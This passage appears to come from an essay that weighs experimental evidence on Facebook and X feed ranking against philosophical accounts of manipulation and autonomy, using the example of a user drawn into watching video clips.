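Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common fear that Facebook traps people among those who agree with them. For three months, the experiment lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's politics. Among 23,377 participants, such sources supplied 36.2 per cent of the posts the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The treated group also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

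Their opinions did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out a shift of 0.12 standard deviations or more in each. One reason may be that politics makes up only about 7 per cent of what a typical user sees on Facebook. Users also reacted to a higher share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which slightly counteracted the change.

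A companion experiment compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, the comparison needed to test Foer's claim about narrowed options. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the researchers studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave some of them a feed with the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Polarization and other political attitudes again stayed much the same.

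So the ranking changed what people noticed, though not consistently for the worse. The drop in time spent is the best evidence here that ranking holds people's attention. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* cautions that a chronological feed is a poor baseline, because it mixes friends' comments with posts from every group and doesn't hold back people who post constantly. Some users may have left sooner because the new feed was badly organised.

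The same collaboration reduced the number of reshared posts in some users' feeds. This did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

### Reranked feeds

More recent experiments have changed political feelings slightly. The 9,386 participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) installed a browser extension that rearranged Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers, so the study did not need the platforms' cooperation. From September 2024 to February 2025, participants saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or posts that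 broke political stereotypes.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change undid roughly two and a half years of growth. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with the 2.1-point fall that Piccardi and colleagues achieved in ten days by pushing polarizing posts down the feed on X.

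Stray and colleagues found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and rose by 19 seconds on X. With ten main outcomes, one or two small effects could appear by chance, so the fall in hostility needs to be replicated. A successful replication would mean that the choice of algorithm affects how people feel about their opponents, and that platforms could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement.

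### One change and the whole system

All these feed experiments compare one version of a feed with another for between a week and six months, mostly among people who had already used the platforms for years. Foer's claim is about the whole system's effect on people over a much longer time, which can't be calculated by multiplying the experimental results. If the 2012 effect of 0.02 standard deviations built up every week, it would reach a full standard deviation within a year, a very large effect, but if it faded each week, it would still be 0.02 after ten years. The 2012 experiment lasted one week, which is too short to show which would happen.

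Nyhan and colleagues say that their design could not capture effects that had accumulated over years. They found no sign that people who had joined Facebook long ago responded differently from newer users. This is weak evidence against a large cumulative effect, though people who joined early may differ in other ways.

Some effects may also outlast the algorithm that caused them. Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between its ranked and chronological feeds. Turning the ranking on made some political opinions more conservative, but turning it off did not move them back, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. If Facebook works in a similar way, the null results of 2020 are less reassuring than they look, because those experiments changed the feeds of people already influenced by years of ranking.

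*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested the whole product more directly by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were slightly happier and less polarized, and they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the payments ended, which gives some support to Foer's suspicion that people use it more out of habit than because they value it. A larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election, also led by Allcott, found effects close to zero on polarization and turnout.

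Even someone who deactivates an account lives among people who use Facebook and reads magazines whose editors write for Facebook. When Facebook promoted video, publishers everywhere made more of it, which affected readers with or without accounts. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people gives publishers no reason to behave differently. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who make posts would adapt to the algorithms. To measure this influence, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole country and compare that country with another.

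## When influence by a feed counts as a loss of autonomy

Whether a feed takes away people's autonomy depends on how it influences them, not on how large the effect is. A friend's advice can change someone's career without making them less free. Philosophers disagree about which features of an influence make it a threat to autonomy.

Foer's complaint about video is a good test case. Suppose Facebook gives video more weight in News Feed because video earns more from advertising. A user named Nora opens News Feed after dinner to see what her friends are doing, but watches clips for an hour. Nobody lied to her or stopped her from leaving.

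Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, describe a similar change at YouTube. Its software had recommended the videos most likely to get a click, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people would keep watching, partly to show them more advertisements. Watch time then grew by 50 per cent a year until 2015, though some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

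### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the most careful philosophical account of a worry much like Foer's. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Nearly everyone shares some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, while others are personal, such as a particular fear. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

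This account separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh, while a coercer removes options until only one is reasonable, as a robber does with a gun. Persuasion is nearly always acceptable and coercion hardly ever is, but both happen in the open. The robber's victim can explain why he handed over his wallet, whereas a manipulated person misunderstands her own reasons and feels "played" if she finds out.

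Susser and colleagues think this harms autonomy, which for them has two parts. A person needs the competence to think through her choices and act on them, and her motives must be authentic, meaning that she would endorse them as her own if she reflected on them. Manipulation can lead her towards ends she did not choose, or make her act for reasons that are not really hers. It does some harm even when it benefits her. If someone secretly cures a man of a bad habit, he is healthier, but he no longer understands his own behaviour. They accept that the benefit can sometimes outweigh the harm, for example when manipulating someone is the only way to save his life.

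If Nora takes her feed for a plain record of what her friends have been doing, the influence on her is covert. But under the definition, it is manipulation only if Facebook also exploits a weakness. If the software has found that she scrolls longest when she is tired or lonely, and shows her more clips at those times, that looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", though the company denied using such information to target advertisements.

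Suppose instead that the software has correctly learned only that Nora likes cooking videos. Facebook does not seem to be exploiting a weakness in this case, just as a bookshop does not exploit one by putting thrillers in its window. A ranking algorithm that maximises watch time treats an hour of watching when she is lonely the same as an hour of cooking videos she enjoys. This is a good reason to worry about such algorithms, but it also means that an hour of watching is not enough to show manipulation.

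### From manipulation to lost autonomy

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, replied to Susser and colleagues in the same journal. Hancock had co-written Facebook's emotional contagion study. Klenk and Hancock split the argument into three claims: online technologies influence their users, this influence is manipulative, and manipulative influence undermines autonomy. They consider the first claim well supported, although the small effects in the feed experiments raise the question of how large the influence is. They challenge the third claim.

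Klenk and Hancock accuse Susser and colleagues of treating the link between manipulation and lost autonomy as true by definition, like the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried. They think it is more like the link between bottles and plastic. Even if most bottles are plastic, knowing that something is a bottle isn't enough to know that it is plastic. Researchers therefore have to check whether manipulation leads to a loss of autonomy.

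Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which helps people escape social expectations and decide for themselves how to live. It reminds users of their goals and prompts them to question their motives. Cordula, a keen user, trains for a triathlon and stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional to her. She endorses these changes on reflection, so she seems autonomous, yet Klenk and Hancock have a "nagging sense" that the app has too much power over her and is manipulating her.

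The example doesn't work very well against Susser and colleagues. Cordula chose the app, knows what it is for, and uses it to examine her motives. The app manipulates her in their sense only if it also hides something from her and exploits a weakness. Otherwise, her autonomy is not evidence that people can remain autonomous while someone manipulates them.

Klenk and Hancock's more general argument is better. If Cordula endorses eating healthily, one can ask what led her to endorse it, what led to that, and so on, and somebody could have interfered at any point. If autonomy required the whole chain to be free of interference, almost nobody would be autonomous, so presumably a person can be manipulated to some extent and still be autonomous enough. Susser and colleagues could answer that each instance of manipulation takes away a little autonomy. That may be right, but then somebody has to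 find out how much, and a single hour of video might take away too little to matter.

So the call for empirical testing is sound, but the test Klenk and Hancock suggest is less promising. They propose studying the experiences that make people feel their autonomy is compromised. People who have been successfully manipulated do not know it and may feel fine. Most participants in Eslami's study felt more in control after learning about the algorithm, though Facebook kept ranking their posts. A better test would ask Nora beforehand how she wants to spend the evening and compare her answer with what she does. It would then show her how the ranking worked and ask whether she still endorses how she spent the hour.

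### If the user knows about the ranking

Suppose Nora has read that Facebook favours video because video is profitable. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the influence is no longer covert if she understands it well enough, because she can allow for it when she decides whether to keep watching. But they set a high standard for understanding, which requires her to know who is influencing her, how and why. Privacy notices rarely achieve this because they either leave out important details or are long enough to overwhelm the reader. Susser and colleagues also point out that people stop noticing the tools they use every day, so Nora may know how the feed works and still not think about it while she is watching.

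Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a trick would no longer count as manipulation when the victim happened to see through it. Governments might then conclude that they should educate users instead of restraining companies.

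Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do something without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons for doing it. If Facebook promoted video to keep people watching and would have done so whether or not this helped them see a reason to watch, the change was manipulative. It makes no difference on this definition whether Nora knows about the ranking, can switch it off or regrets the hour.

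Klenk accepts that such a simple definition also covers parents who get small children to behave without explaining why, and he does not treat manipulation as always wrong. Calling the feed manipulative in this sense therefore leaves open whether Nora has lost any autonomy.

### Reasons and projects

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*, 2025), Joris Graff argues that manipulation is the wrong place to start. Most definitions require a manipulator with intentions, and it is unclear who that would be. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend. Each employee may have meant something harmless, and few people would be comfortable attributing intentions to the algorithm. This objection only partly applies to the video example, since somebody at Facebook presumably decided to favour video for the money. But nobody need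 have intended to catch Nora when she was tired, because software trained to increase watch time could learn to do that by itself.

Graff therefore judges online influence by its effect on users. He argues that it is wrong if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, where a person can be at fault even if they didn't want anyone to get cancer and no one has proved that the asbestos caused a particular case.

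For Graff, autonomy requires the ability to respond to good reasons and to make decisions that fit one's wider commitments and plans. Both are matters of degree. His example is Alice, who has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties, she begins to feel that her own life is dull, and she then buys concert tickets through an advertisement. A concert can be a good way to spend an evening, and one concert does little harm. Alice loses autonomy if this keeps happening and she never gets round to learning French.

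Nora also has a reason to watch if she enjoys the clips. If she had nothing else planned, she probably lost no autonomy by spending the hour on them. If she is trying to finish a degree and the same thing happens four nights a week, she has lost some, even if every clip was good. Telling her why she sees each clip would help her judge whether she has a good reason to watch it. It would do less to help her finish her degree, because learning that she tends to watch such clips when tired would not make her less tired.

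An off switch does more to protect autonomy. Rubel and colleagues discuss a setting in Uber's app for drivers that lines up the next passenger before the current trip ends. They find it acceptable as a default because drivers can change it and may have their own reasons for keeping it, such as wanting to reach an earnings target without deciding again after every ride. They are much more critical of a scheme that gave drivers higher fares for completing enough rides, under which one man did 94 in about three days. Leaving Facebook's video ranking on looks more like Nora's own choice if she can easily turn it off and Facebook doesn't quietly turn it back on, but less so if she means to turn it off every Sunday and never does.

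Nora's regret is weaker evidence than it seems, because people regret plenty of things they freely chose. They may also fail to regret a real loss of autonomy. Graff suggests that if Alice keeps failing to study, she may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages, and then she would have nothing to regret. Regret that returns week after week, despite resolutions to stop, is better evidence that the feed is getting in the way of what Nora wants to do.

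Graff does not show how often any of this happens. He says his examples are mostly illustrations, and he reports that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive. His argument also depends on social media being different from other distractions, since television can distract people from learning French too. He answers that social media software can follow a user's behaviour from moment to moment and exploit passing moods in a way that ordinary life does not. This claim about risk is plausible, but the size of the risk remains unknown.

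### The right to hold attention

Mike Godwin, a lawyer, doubts that the danger is new. His *Everything that’s wrong with social media companies and big tech platforms* (R Street Institute, 2018) answers two other critics of Facebook, the former Google employee Tristan Harris and the early Facebook investor Roger McNamee, but much of it applies to Foer as well. Godwin points out that all communication gives people thoughts they would not otherwise have had. Writers study how to make their words stick in readers' minds, and he says this "is not an assault on your agency". He also says that critics once made similar complaints about television, comic books, dime novels and, in the seventeenth century, the theatre.

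The historical argument repeats Thierer's, and a new medium could still differ from the old ones. Godwin's point about writers is stronger because it shows that trying to hold someone's attention isn't enough to reduce their autonomy. Facebook wants money while Nora wants entertainment, but that difference alone doesn't reduce her autonomy either, since a baker and his customers also want different things.

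But Godwin criticises Harris for blurring the difference between persuading people and influencing them unconsciously, and that difference weakens Godwin's own comparison with writers. Someone reading an essay has the whole argument in front of her, and other readers of the same text can point out its tricks. Nora cannot see what the ranking left out, and nobody else has her feed. The comparison is a good defence of the people who make the clips but a poorer one of the software that chooses them. Godwin does welcome more transparency about how such products influence people.

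### Applying this to Foer's three claims

These philosophers offer little support for Foer's claim about fewer options. Coercion works by taking away options, but Nora could have closed the app or looked up her friends' pages. The ranking may still harm her if it buries a post she would have cared about, such as a friend's news that he is moving abroad, but the problem then is that she did not know she had a reason to look.

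Hidden steering is a stronger case of lost autonomy. On Susser and colleagues' account, it reduces autonomy if the feed also exploits a weakness, and on Graff's, if it repeatedly pulls people away from their own plans. Foer argues well that the steering is hidden, but he gives much less support for these further conditions, apart from his remark that companies play on each person's anxieties. The examples of Marianne and the tired Nora also suggest that openness about the algorithm would solve less of the problem than his emphasis on invisibility implies.

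People can hand decisions to machines without anything being hidden from them. If Nora lets the feed choose her evening's viewing because she finds choosing tedious, she may be exercising her autonomy, especially if she spends the time she saves on something she cares about more. But she may also get worse at making and keeping her own plans, which Graff counts as a loss of autonomy. How much this matters depends on what she hands over. Few people insist on choosing their next cooking video themselves, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, and felt this more strongly about his career.
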